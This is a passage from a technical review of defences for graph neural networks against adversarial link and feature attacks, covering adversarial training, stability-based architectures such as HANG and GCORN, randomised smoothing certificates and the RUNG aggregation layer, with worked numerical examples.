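For most graphs, they used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, and held back 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes served as unlabelled training data. They still used self-training, but the pseudo-labels no longer covered any test nodes.

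They also replaced the GCN, because it has little room to adapt. A GCN's learned weights decide which features matter, but the share each neighbour gets in the sum is fixed by the degrees. GPRGNN first applies an MLP to each node's features to get $H$, and then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH\right),$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $K=10$. GRAND's propagation has the same form, but with all the weights fixed at $1/(K+1)$. Here training sets the $\gamma_k$, so the network can learn how far to trust a node's own features and how far to trust nodes one, two or more links away. Gosch and colleagues call the combination with adversarial training robust diffusion.

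With $K=1$, the network's score for the target paper $t$ is $\gamma_0\times 1+\gamma_1\times 1.5$ before the attack and $\gamma_0\times 1-\gamma_1\times 0.18$ after it. With $\gamma_0=0.8$ and $\gamma_1=0.2$, the score falls only from 1.10 to 0.76, and the prediction stays the same. But the same weights give the paper $p$, whose own words are misleading, a score of −0.5, while equal weights would have given it +0.25. Training against too strong an attacker therefore pushes the network towards ignoring links, including the useful ones.

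### Limits around each node

This happened when the only limit was a global budget. The learned weights were large for $k=0$ and $k=2$, somewhat smaller for $k=4$, and close to zero for all odd $k$. A walk of even length can return to its starting node, so the even terms mostly carry a node's own features back to it. The network therefore used little of the graph, which made it very robust.

A global budget doesn't limit the number of changes to any single node. Gosch and colleagues calculated that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while most papers in the dataset have fewer than three links. Even at moderate budgets, they found that most of the successfully attacked nodes had received more changes than they had links. That many changes can alter a node's true class, so a network that learns to resist them may be learning to predict the wrong class.

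They therefore proposed locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), a version of PR-BCD that keeps the global budget and also limits the changes at each node to half its number of links, rounded down. The two attacks differ in the projection that follows each gradient step. LR-BCD sorts the candidate changes by their values and goes down the list, accepting a change only if it stays within the global budget and the limits of both its end nodes. Sorting is fast, so LR-BCD scales as well as PR-BCD.

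Rounding down makes the limit strict for nodes with few links. A paper with one link may not gain or lose any, and a paper with two or three may gain or lose only one. The limit would forbid the example's attack on $t$, because $t$ has one link. An attacker could still attack such a paper by changing its neighbours' links. Gosch and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to find the right local budget and leave the choice to experts on each application.

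With this limit in training, GPRGNN kept substantial weights on its neighbours and was still robust.

### Results on small graphs

All attacks in the main tests were adaptive. The table gives accuracy in per cent under LR-BCD with a global budget of 25%. The last column shows results for self-training combined with adversarial training, which used LR-BCD at a budget of 20%.

| Graph | GCN | Soft Median | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, both |
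|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 61.5 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 52.8 | – | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

The full method performed best on every graph, and it did no worse than a GCN on clean graphs. On Citeseer without an attack, for example, it reached 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the GCN.

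Adversarial training accounts for only part of GPRGNN's gain in robustness. On Citeseer, self-training accounts for 12.9 of the 19.3 points gained. On Cora, adversarial training added 2.4 points, about the same as the standard error over the three random splits. Its contribution was clearer on Cora-ML (8.9 points) and PubMed (12.9 points). Self-training thus remained an important source of robustness even where it could not leak the answers. The comparison with Soft Median is also uneven, because Soft Median was trained without pseudo-labels. On Citeseer and Cora, self-training alone put GPRGNN ahead of it.

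The architecture mattered at least as much. A GCN with both kinds of training reached 56.2% on Citeseer, 14 points below GPRGNN and also below Soft Median with ordinary training. In a separate comparison by Gosch and colleagues on Citeseer, GRAND kept 59.7% at the same budget, while the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.6%.

Attacks without the local limits were stronger. On Citeseer, PR-BCD at 25% reduced the accuracy of the GPRGNN in the last column, which was trained with LR-BCD, to 60.9%, compared with 70.1% under LR-BCD. Training with PR-BCD instead raised accuracy under PR-BCD to 64.3% and lowered it under LR-BCD to 68.5%, so each network outperformed the other against the attack it had trained on.

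On Squirrel, where linked pages often differ in class, the full method kept 33.8% accuracy under the LR-BCD attack, compared with 28.4% for ordinary GPRGNN and 15.8% for the GCN. On this dataset, though, it lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 40.0% to 37.8%.

A stricter test would include an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels, since a network that mostly uses a node's own features resembles an MLP. The accuracy tables contain no such baseline. It would also help in interpreting the certificates, which Gosch and colleagues computed by randomised smoothing. On Citeseer, 69.1% of predictions were correct and certified against three added links for GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD, compared with 62.0% for Soft Median and 1.7% for the GCN. The smoothing deletes each link with a probability of 60% and adds each missing link with a probability of 1%. In a graph of about 2,100 papers, this gives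 each paper about 21 random links, where it had three or four real ones. A network that ignored the links would do very well on this measure. The GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD, which uses the links least, has the best score, 70.7%.

### Large graphs

Xu and colleagues' version uses full PGD, which would take several terabytes of memory on the ogbn-arxiv graph of 170,000 papers. With LR-BCD, Gosch and colleagues needed less than 20 gigabytes and about ten seconds per training pass. At their limit of 3,000 passes, a run would take a little over eight hours.

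The benefit was much smaller there. With a budget of 5% in both training and attack, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD from 54.6% to 55.9%. Under PR-BCD, the same network scored 53.4%, slightly below the 54.0% of a network with ordinary training. Training with PR-BCD lowered accuracy under this attack further, to 52.0%. At an attack budget of 10%, it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.4%.

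Gosch and colleagues emphasise that, once GPRGNN had been adversarially trained at a budget of 10%, an attacker needed twice as many changes to push its accuracy below the MLP's. This is compatible with the small gain in accuracy, because accuracy falls slowly at these budgets. Ordinary GPRGNN lost only 2.3 points under LR-BCD when the budget rose from 5% to 10%, so an attacker must change many more links to cancel a small gain.

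Two differences from the small graphs may explain the weak result. All training nodes in ogbn-arxiv have labels, so self-training adds nothing. The attack used in training is also weak for a graph of this size, so the network may never have been trained on the changes that hurt it most. The attack takes 20 steps, compared with at least 400 in the final test, and considers three million candidate links at a time out of about 14 billion pairs.

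### Later work and poisoning

Later papers have mostly studied evasion attacks. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) proposes another form of adversarial training and focuses on attacks on already trained networks. *EvA* (2025) tests an evolutionary attack on networks trained against a 20% attack budget, and it uses the inductive setting to avoid the false robustness that Gosch and colleagues described. An evolutionary attack is a useful check because it does not rely on gradients, and a network trained against gradient attacks might learn to make its gradients misleading instead of becoming robust.

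*AdvSynGNN* (2026) trains a generator to produce the changes to the graph. Its objective places the maximum inside the average over nodes:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\mathcal U}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A+\delta;x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker may therefore choose a different altered graph for every node, whereas the min-max objective above uses the same altered graph for all nodes. An average of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average, so this objective is the more pessimistic one for the same set of changes. But $\mathcal U$ contains only changes that the generator can produce, and the objective does not protect against an attacker who finds others.

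None of this answers the objection about poisoning. Suppose $t$ has no label and the attacker adds the link to the paper with the value −4 before training. The first network gives $t$ a score of −0.18 and therefore the pseudo-label "neural networks". Adversarial training then teaches the second network to keep this wrong class under every permitted change to the graph, including deleting the hostile link.

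## Networks with stability guarantees

Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of change found by the attack algorithm used in training. Other defences start from a theorem that bounds how much the output can change when the input changes. To be useful against link attacks, the theorem must hold for changes as large as a whole link, because an attacker cannot add a fraction of one.

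### Layers as steps of a heat equation

Graph neural diffusion, the other model abbreviated GRAND, treats a node's features as heat that flows along the links. Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021), in *GRAND: Graph Neural Diffusion*, described this flow by

$$\frac{dX(t)}{dt} = \big(A(X)-I\big)\,X(t).$$

Here $A(X)$ holds attention weights, which are zero for unlinked nodes and sum to 1 for each node, so every node moves towards a weighted average of its neighbours. The simplest way to solve the equation is to repeat the update $X_{k+1} = X_k + \tau(A-I)X_k$ with step size $\tau$, where each step acts as one layer.

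Chamberlain and colleagues prove that this scheme is stable for $\tau$ between 0 and 1. An implicit scheme, which solves a system of linear equations at each step, is stable for any positive $\tau$. Stability means that for every tolerance $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that two solutions that start within $\delta$ of each other stay within $\epsilon$ forever. They also show that no value leaves the range of the starting values.

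Both results compare different features on the same graph. They do not cover an added link, because it changes $A$, so the clean and attacked networks solve different equations.

In the earlier example, the target paper $t$ has the value 1 and its neighbour $a$ has 2. The attacker links $t$ to $b$, which has the value −4, as does $b$'s only other neighbour. With equal weights for all neighbours and $\tau = 0.5$, $t$ moves to 1.5 on the clean graph and stays there. On the attacked graph, $t$ reaches 0 after one step and −0.31 after two, so the prediction flips. All four papers eventually settle at −1.33. Every value stays between −4 and 2 throughout, consistent with the theorem.

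### The 2022 analysis of changed links

Song, Wang and colleagues (2022; not the Song of GPromptShield) directly addressed changes to links in *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*. They consider plain heat flow with fixed weights and change the adjacency matrix by a matrix $E$. In Proposition 1, they state that as the norm $\varepsilon = \lVert E\rVert$ tends to zero, the final features differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This does not cover link changes on an unweighted graph, because adding even one link puts two ones into $E$ and gives it a norm of at least 1.

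The proof relies on an inequality that does not require a small change:

$$\big\lVert e^{-t\Delta}-e^{-t\tilde\Delta}\big\rVert \;\le\; t\,\lVert\Delta-\tilde\Delta\rVert\;\lVert e^{-t\Delta}\rVert\; e^{\,t\lVert\Delta-\tilde\Delta\rVert}.$$

Here $\Delta = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ is the normalised graph Laplacian, $\tilde\Delta$ is its altered version, and $e^{-t\Delta}$ turns the starting features into those at time $t$. For the four papers in the example, $\lVert\Delta-\tilde\Delta\rVert$ is about 0.64. At $t=1$, the default diffusion length in Song and colleagues' experiments, the right side of the bound is about 1.20. The left side cannot exceed 1, because the eigenvalues of both exponentials lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information about this link.

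The proof also concludes that the difference decays over time, which would require every eigenvalue of $\Delta$ to be positive. But a graph Laplacian always has a zero eigenvalue, and in the example the difference between the two graphs never disappears.

Song and colleagues also proposed mean curvature flow and Beltrami flow, which slow the exchange around nodes whose neighbours have very different features. They tested all the flows on the nodes with the fewest links, using two injection attacks computed on a GCN. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after one of these attacks, SPEIT.

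| Network | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 79.7 → 38.1 | 69.8 → 26.0 | 84.9 → 40.9 |
| Plain heat flow | 78.9 → 38.7 | 69.5 → 23.0 | 86.3 → 40.8 |
| Graph neural diffusion | 74.9 → 55.7 | 69.5 → 39.9 | 88.9 → 39.4 |
| Mean curvature flow | 76.0 → 60.7 | 70.5 → 65.4 | 88.5 → 87.1 |
| Beltrami flow | 75.9 → 61.9 | 70.1 → 66.5 | 86.9 → 86.7 |
| GNNGuard | 79.4 → 78.5 | 69.7 → 69.7 | 84.8 → 84.4 |

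Plain heat flow, the only version that Proposition 1 covers, did no better than GAT here, although it did better under the other attack, TDGIA. The large gains came from the two flows that, like GNNGuard's filter, respond to dissimilar neighbours.

Song and colleagues also aimed both attacks directly at each network. Under SPEIT on Cora, Beltrami flow's accuracy then fell to 49.0%, while GNNGuard's was 80.2%, slightly higher than on the clean graph. GNNGuard's score is unlikely to be its worst case, because injection attacks that preserve similarity had already defeated it on Cora. SPEIT was not designed to get past GNNGuard's filter, and access to the network's weights was evidently not enough to make it succeed.

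### HANG: conserving energy

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, asked which kind of stability actually helps against attacks. They distinguish several:

| Notion | What it promises | Does it compare two graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded input, bounded output | Bounded features stay bounded | No |
| Lyapunov stability | A start near an equilibrium stays near it | No |
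| Asymptotic stability | It also converges to the equilibrium | No |
| Structural stability | A small change in the equation keeps the overall pattern of solutions | Yes, for small changes |
| Conservative stability | A quantity such as energy stays constant | No |

They argue that Lyapunov stability alone does not make a classifier robust. Their example is a system whose two coordinates shrink as $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-5t}$. One point starts at (0, 1) and another at (0.01, 1). By $t=2$ both are close to the origin, but the second point's first coordinate is about 30 times as large as its second. The tiny initial difference now dominates that point's position, so a linear classifier can easily separate the two. Structural stability preserves the pattern of flow when a link changes, but this does not help if all classes flow to the same equilibrium.

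HANG, their own network, borrows from Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes systems without friction. Every node has a position $q$, which holds its features, and a momentum $p$. A small graph network computes a single energy $H$ for the whole graph, and the features follow

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

The energy stays constant because its rate of change is $\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a local attack cannot easily divert nodes from their trajectories while the energy of the whole graph stays fixed.

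The theorem does not establish this. The links are part of $H$, so adding a link changes the energy function, and the original and altered networks conserve different functions. Even on a fixed graph, conserving energy does not keep two solutions close together. A frictionless pendulum conserves energy, but one push may send it over the top while a slightly weaker push does not.

They also prove that the features stay bounded if $H$ grows without limit as $q$ and $p$ do. The energy function they give for HANG does not meet this condition, because it passes everything through a tanh, which never exceeds 1.

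The tested HANG network did not conserve energy exactly, because the experiments used three Euler steps of size 1. For the simplest energy, $H=(q^2+p^2)/2$, one step turns $(q,p)$ into $(q+p,\,p-q)$ and doubles the energy, so three steps multiply it by eight. On Citeseer, a solver designed to preserve energy gave 70.6% accuracy under an injection attack, compared with 72.3% for Euler. Exact conservation therefore does not seem to be the source of HANG's robustness.

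A second version, HANG-quad, splits the energy into a part that is quadratic in $p$ and a part $U(q)$. An equilibrium is then Lyapunov stable if it lies at a strict local minimum of $U$, by a theorem of Lagrange and Dirichlet. This guarantee holds only near such a minimum, and nothing ensures that a node's features start there.

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues transferred injection attacks from a surrogate model. They also ran the attacks directly, with full access to the target network. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD.

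| Network | Cora, clean | Cora, transfer | Cora, direct | PubMed, clean | PubMed, transfer | PubMed, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 88.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Graph neural diffusion | 87.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 88.4 | 44.6 | 39.5 |
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 68.6 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.6 |

These are large gains, and HANG keeps much of its lead under the direct attack. HANG-quad's near-immunity is more suspicious. On Citeseer, its accuracy was 72.2% under the direct PGD attack, higher than under the transferred attack (71.1%) or with no attack (71.9%). An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the gradients through HANG-quad were probably misleading.

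Results with a larger attack budget support this suspicion. The tests above allowed 60 added nodes on Cora. With 200, a transferred PGD attack reduced HANG-quad's accuracy to 29.6%, while HANG kept 66.0%. This shows that changes that severely damage HANG-quad's accuracy exist, at least at this budget.

Zhao and colleagues tested HANG and HANG-quad against attacks on existing links only with transferred poisoning, not with an adaptive attack. After Metattack had changed 25% of the links in Polblogs, a network of political blogs, HANG-quad reached 86.9% accuracy, HANG 65.8%, ProGNN 63.2% and a GCN 49.2%.

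### GCORN: near-orthonormal weights

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, kept the GCN's aggregation and constrained its weights instead. They define a network's expected vulnerability as the probability that a random change to the input, no larger than $\epsilon$, moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. For changes to node features, they prove that this probability is at most

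$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\;\hat w\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty .$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat w$ is the largest total weight of the walks of length $L-1$ starting at any one node. The bound therefore shrinks as the weight matrices get smaller.

The proof first shows that no feature change of size $\epsilon$ can move the output by more than $\gamma\sigma$. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds $\sigma$ is at most its average divided by $\sigma$. This second step loses information, so the useful part of the proof is the first step, an ordinary worst-case bound on feature changes. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the first step shows that no permitted change reaches the threshold $\sigma$, so the true vulnerability is zero. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the theorem gives no information, because it bounds a probability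 by $\gamma$ and a probability never exceeds 1.

GCORN lowers the bound by moving each weight matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one, which stretches no direction more than another. In its simplest form, the procedure repeats

$$W \leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^{\mathsf T}W)\big).$$

For a single weight of 0.8, the first round gives 0.944 and the second gives 0.995. Gradients pass through these steps, so the network can train with them in place. The steps bring the spectral norm to 1, but the theorem uses a different norm, which can be as large as 4 for a 16 × 16 orthonormal matrix.

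A second theorem covers links:

$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert X\rVert_2\,P\,(1+LP),\qquad P=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures the change in the normalised adjacency matrix and need not be small, so the theorem covers the addition of a whole link. For the four papers in the example, with two layers and weights of norm 1, $\gamma$ is about $11.6/\sigma$. The bound is informative only for output changes larger than 11.6, and no two outputs of such a network can differ by more than 12.2.

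Expected robustness does not imply worst-case robustness in the usual sense of those terms, although Abbahaddou and colleagues write that it does. Suppose that only one of the about 2,700 links an attacker could add to a paper in Cora changes its predicted class. A random link then has about a 0.04% chance of changing the class, but an attacker who picks the right link succeeds every time. Their method of estimating vulnerability by random sampling has the same problem. With Cora's 1,433 features, a random change to one paper typically moves a linear score about 38 times less than the worst change of the same size.

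The attack results are therefore more informative. Under a direct PGD attack on the features, accuracy on Cora fell to 54.1% for a GCN, 62.5% for RGCN and 71.1% for GCORN. On ogbn-arxiv, GCORN was only slightly more accurate than the GCN, at 68.1% against 67.5%.

The link attacks were standard versions of Metattack, PGD and DICE with a budget of 10%, none of them designed specifically to attack GCORN. GCORN was the most accurate network in 8 of 12 tests. Under Metattack it scored 77.3% on Cora, compared with 73.0% for the GCN, but on PubMed it scored 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard.

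### Injecting noise

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to a hidden layer during both training and inference. The output is then a probability distribution, and they bound the average KL divergence between the distributions before and after a change. For a two-layer GCN, the bounds are

$$\gamma_{\text{features}} = \frac{(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\epsilon)^2}{2\beta},\qquad \gamma_{\text{links}} = \frac{2\,(\lVert W^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert\,\epsilon)^2}{\beta},$$

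where $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. The formulas match a simple calculation. Two Gaussians with the same variance $\beta$ and means a distance $m$ apart have a KL divergence of $m^2/(2\beta)$, so more noise makes them harder to tell apart. This argument works for each permitted change and not only on average.

A small divergence can be used to guarantee a prediction, although it does not protect the prediction by itself. Suppose the noisy network predicts "theory" 90% of the time. To bring this below 50%, an attack has to shift 40 percentage points of probability, which requires a divergence of at least 0.32. For the added link in the example, $\gamma_{\text{links}}$ is about $29.8/\beta$ when the weights have norm 1. To bring this below 0.32, the noise would need a standard deviation of almost 10. The theorem therefore covers the link only with enough noise to overwhelm the features,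 since the largest value in the example is 4.

Under Metattack on Cora, the noisy GCN scored 81.2% at a 5% budget, ahead of Jaccard-GCN at 78.9%, but at 10% it fell behind, scoring 74.5% to Jaccard-GCN's 76.7%. Ennadir and colleagues' main results table has no undefended GCN under attack, so it does not show how much the noise itself contributed.

Under PGD feature attacks on ogbn-arxiv, the noisy GCN reached 64.9%, the best of the four defences tested. In the GCORN paper, Abbahaddou and colleagues report identical figures for the other three and add the missing result for a GCN with no defence. It reached 67.5%, so the noise apparently made the network worse in this test.

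The link attacks were again standard. An adaptive attacker would average the gradients over many noise samples or fix the random seed, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for GRAND.

### Randomised smoothing, link by link

Randomised smoothing also relies on noise. It takes a vote over randomly altered graphs, and it is the method behind the certificates for the Soft Medoid and GPRGNN. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann developed an efficient version for graphs in 2020. Its guarantee can be worked out by hand for a single link.

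Suppose, as in Gosch and colleagues' tests, that each copy of the graph loses every existing link with a probability of 60% and gains every missing link with a probability of 1%. The attacker adds a link between $t$ and $b$. This changes how often that one link appears in the copies and nothing else:

| Link between $t$ and $b$ | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Present in a copy | 0.01 | 0.40 |
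| Absent from a copy | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Let 90% of the copies of the clean graph vote for "theory". In the worst case, all these votes come from copies without the link, because the attack makes such copies rarer. Their share then falls to

$$0.90\times\frac{0.60}{0.99}\approx 0.545 .$$

"Theory" still has a majority, so this link cannot change the vote. The calculation does not depend on the identity of $b$ or on any property of the network, so it holds for any link the attacker could add. This is a worst-case guarantee for whole links, which none of the stability theorems above provides in a useful form.

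The same reasoning gives the share of votes needed for other attacks. One added link requires 82.5%, one deleted link 69.7%, and two added links 98.6%. Because the required share rises so steeply with additions, certificates against them usually cover very few links. The defender has to estimate the share from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for "theory", the true share is at least about 88% with 99% confidence, which is enough for one added link.

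Abbahaddou and colleagues report certificates of this kind on Cora for feature changes, and Ennadir and colleagues report them for link changes. Both defences improved on the GCN. But these guarantees come from the vote, not from the papers' own bounds.

### Certificates against poisoning

The vote above assumes a network that the attacker could not influence during training. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) certify networks against poisoning in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They avoid retraining for every possible change by studying very wide networks, whose training follows a fixed formula, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how strongly each training node influences each prediction. They can then write the attacker's problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software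 can solve. Their certificates cover changes to node features.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2025), by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, applies the approach to flipped training labels. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so the program describes the attack exactly, and its solution shows whether a given number of flips can change a prediction. Neither certificate covers added links, which would change the kernel itself.

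## RUNG: removing the bias of median-like aggregation

Soft Median limits how far one hostile neighbour can move a node's features, but several together can still change the prediction. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) set out to explain and remove this weakness. They first attacked single nodes of Cora ML and Citeseer in a range of defended networks, of which only Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly beat an undefended GCN. These three had similar accuracy at most attack budgets, although their layers look quite different, and all fell below the MLP baseline as the budget grew.

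On Cora ML, the MLP classified 72.6% of the targets correctly. At a budget of half the target's links, Soft Median scored 62.7% and TWIRLS 60.7%, compared with 12.0% for the GCN. At a budget of 200%, Soft Median fell to 8.7% and TWIRLS to 12.0%. The evidence for ElasticGNN is weaker because Hou and colleagues did not know how to attack it adaptively, so they tested it only on graphs altered to fool other networks.

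### ElasticGNN and TWIRLS

Both networks treat aggregation as an optimisation problem. A GCN's aggregation is a step towards making the sum of squared differences across all links smaller,

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $f_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its degree. Squaring makes large differences very costly, so a link between two unrelated papers has a strong influence on both. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, added the same differences without the square:

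$$\min_F\;\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{(i,j)}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_i^{(0)}$ is the output of an MLP for node $i$, and the first term keeps the result close to it. ElasticGNN approaches the solution in five or ten rounds. Each round starts with ordinary averaging and mixes in the MLP's output. The network also stores a correction for every link. It adds the current difference between the values at the link's two ends to this correction, shortens the result to length $\lambda_1$ if it is longer, and uses it to draw the two values together. The cap limits the influence of the unsquared term on each link.

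Liu and colleagues tested the network on graphs poisoned by Metattack and compared it with GCN and GAT, but not with other defences. With 20% of the links in Cora changed, the GCN reached 60.0% accuracy, a version with only the squared term 67.7%, and the full network 70.5%. On Polblogs the figures were 51.3%, 65.5% and 77.5%, while on Citeseer the unsquared term added nothing with the same share of links changed. Much of the gain over the GCN therefore came from the rest of the design, in which an MLP runs first and each aggregation step reuses its output.

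*Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents TWIRLS, which solves a similar problem by iteratively reweighted least squares. TWIRLS weights each link based on the distance $z$ between the two nodes it joins, takes an averaging step with these weights, and can then recompute them. When the penalty is the unsquared distance, the weight is $1/(2z)$, so links between distant nodes count for less.

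On Cora, after a Metattack computed on a GCN had changed 20% of the links, TWIRLS reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 62.9% without reweighting and 70.5% for GNNGuard. On Citeseer it reached 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for GNNGuard. According to their appendix, Yang and colleagues ran these attack tests with a penalty that sets the weight to zero beyond a certain distance, much as RUNG later does, rather than with the plain unsquared penalty. Hou and colleagues treat the unsquared penalty as the default and test the version with a cut-off separately.

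### How hostile links add up

A link's pull is the slope of its penalty, which measures how strongly the link draws its two ends together. At a difference of $y$, the squared penalty $y^2$ has a pull of $2y$, which grows without limit. The unsquared penalty $y$ has a pull of 1 however large the difference is. Making a hostile paper more extreme therefore doesn't increase its pull, but an attacker can add more papers, each with a pull of 1.

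For a single node with no other terms, minimising the sum of unsquared differences gives the median of its neighbours. Suppose the genuine neighbours have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the median is 2. One hostile neighbour at −10 moves it to 1.5, two to 1, three to 0.5 and four to 0, a shift of two units even though the hostile values are still in the minority. Hou and colleagues call this shift the estimation bias and compare it with a known problem with the lasso, a regression method with an unsquared penalty. The lasso shrinks large coefficients by the same amount as small ones, although only the small ones need removing.

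They present Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN as approximate solutions of the same unsquared problem, which would explain both their similar accuracy and their common failure. This is only roughly true, because ElasticGNN usually keeps a squared term as well. In Soft Median, the weights fall exponentially with distance from the median, so a distant neighbour has little direct influence and does harm mainly by shifting that median.

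Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of a common mechanism. Neither HANG nor GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its main spectral patterns, uses an unsquared penalty, yet in the full results both did about as well as Soft Median and TWIRLS at budgets up to 100%. The transfer tests support the unified view better. Except for TWIRLS, networks with unsquared penalties were most vulnerable to attacks computed on one another. Hou and colleagues attribute the exception to TWIRLS computing its weights only once and not always reaching the solution.

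### The penalty and the layer

RUNG, short for robust unbiased aggregation, replaces the unsquared penalty with the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed to reduce the bias of the lasso:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Its slope is $1-y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. A small difference thus has almost the same pull as before, and a difference above $\gamma$ has none. The network looks for features that minimise

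$$\sum_{(i,j)}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert .$$

This problem is hard to solve directly, so RUNG replaces each penalty with a squared difference times a weight. The weight is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $y^2$, which is the slope divided by $2y$:

$$W_{ij}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{2y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right).$$

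With $\gamma=3$, a difference of 1 gives a weight of $0.5-0.167\approx0.33$, and a difference of 5 gives zero. The unsquared penalty would give weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Each weight multiplies its difference, so the distant link would pull as hard as the close one.

Each layer computes these weights from the current features and then updates every node:

$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_i d_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i+\lambda}.$$

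The sums run over the neighbours of $i$, excluding $i$ itself. (The paper's main text omits the factor ½ in the weight, which only changes the effective size of $\lambda$.) If every weight is 1, the update is the same as in APPNP, an undefended network that averages repeatedly and mixes the MLP's output back in each time. RUNG runs an MLP and then ten of these layers, and the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of links.

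Ordinary gradient descent on this problem needs a step size that depends on the graph and on the changing weights. The denominator in RUNG's update removes the need to choose one, and Hou and colleagues prove that no layer increases the objective. Their theorem requires the weight to be "non-decreasing" in $y$, but this must be a slip, since the proof requires a non-increasing weight. RUNG's weight meets that condition.

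Because the new penalty is not convex, lowering the objective does not guarantee reaching the best solution. In the example with the genuine values 0 to 4, hostile values at −10 do not affect an estimate near 2, however many there are. But three hostile values are enough to make the sum of penalties lowest at −10, because they coincide while the genuine values are spread out. RUNG avoids this point only because it starts from the node's own MLP output and keeps returning to it. In a simulation by Hou and colleagues, the estimate stayed near the genuine points with up to 45% outliers, but moved to the outliers once they were in the majority.

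### A layer under attack

In the earlier three-paper example, the target $t$ has the value 1 and its neighbour $a$ has 2. The attacker links $t$ to neural-network papers, each with the value −4 and one other link. The table shows the result for $t$ after one layer, with $\gamma=3$ and $\lambda=1/9$, values that Hou and colleagues also used. A negative result is a wrong prediction.

| Hostile links | GCN | Unsquared penalty | RUNG |
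|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 1 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 2 | −1.35 | 0.26 | 1.67 |
| 3 | −2.27 | −0.38 | 1.51 |

With one hostile link and the unsquared penalty, $a$ and the hostile paper pull $t$ equally in opposite directions, so $t$ stays at its own value of 1. Each further hostile link lowers the result by about 0.7. RUNG's result hardly changes, because the hostile link gets a weight of only 0.007. The weight is this small because the difference across the link, which division by $\sqrt{d}$ reduces from 5 to 2.89, is just below the threshold.

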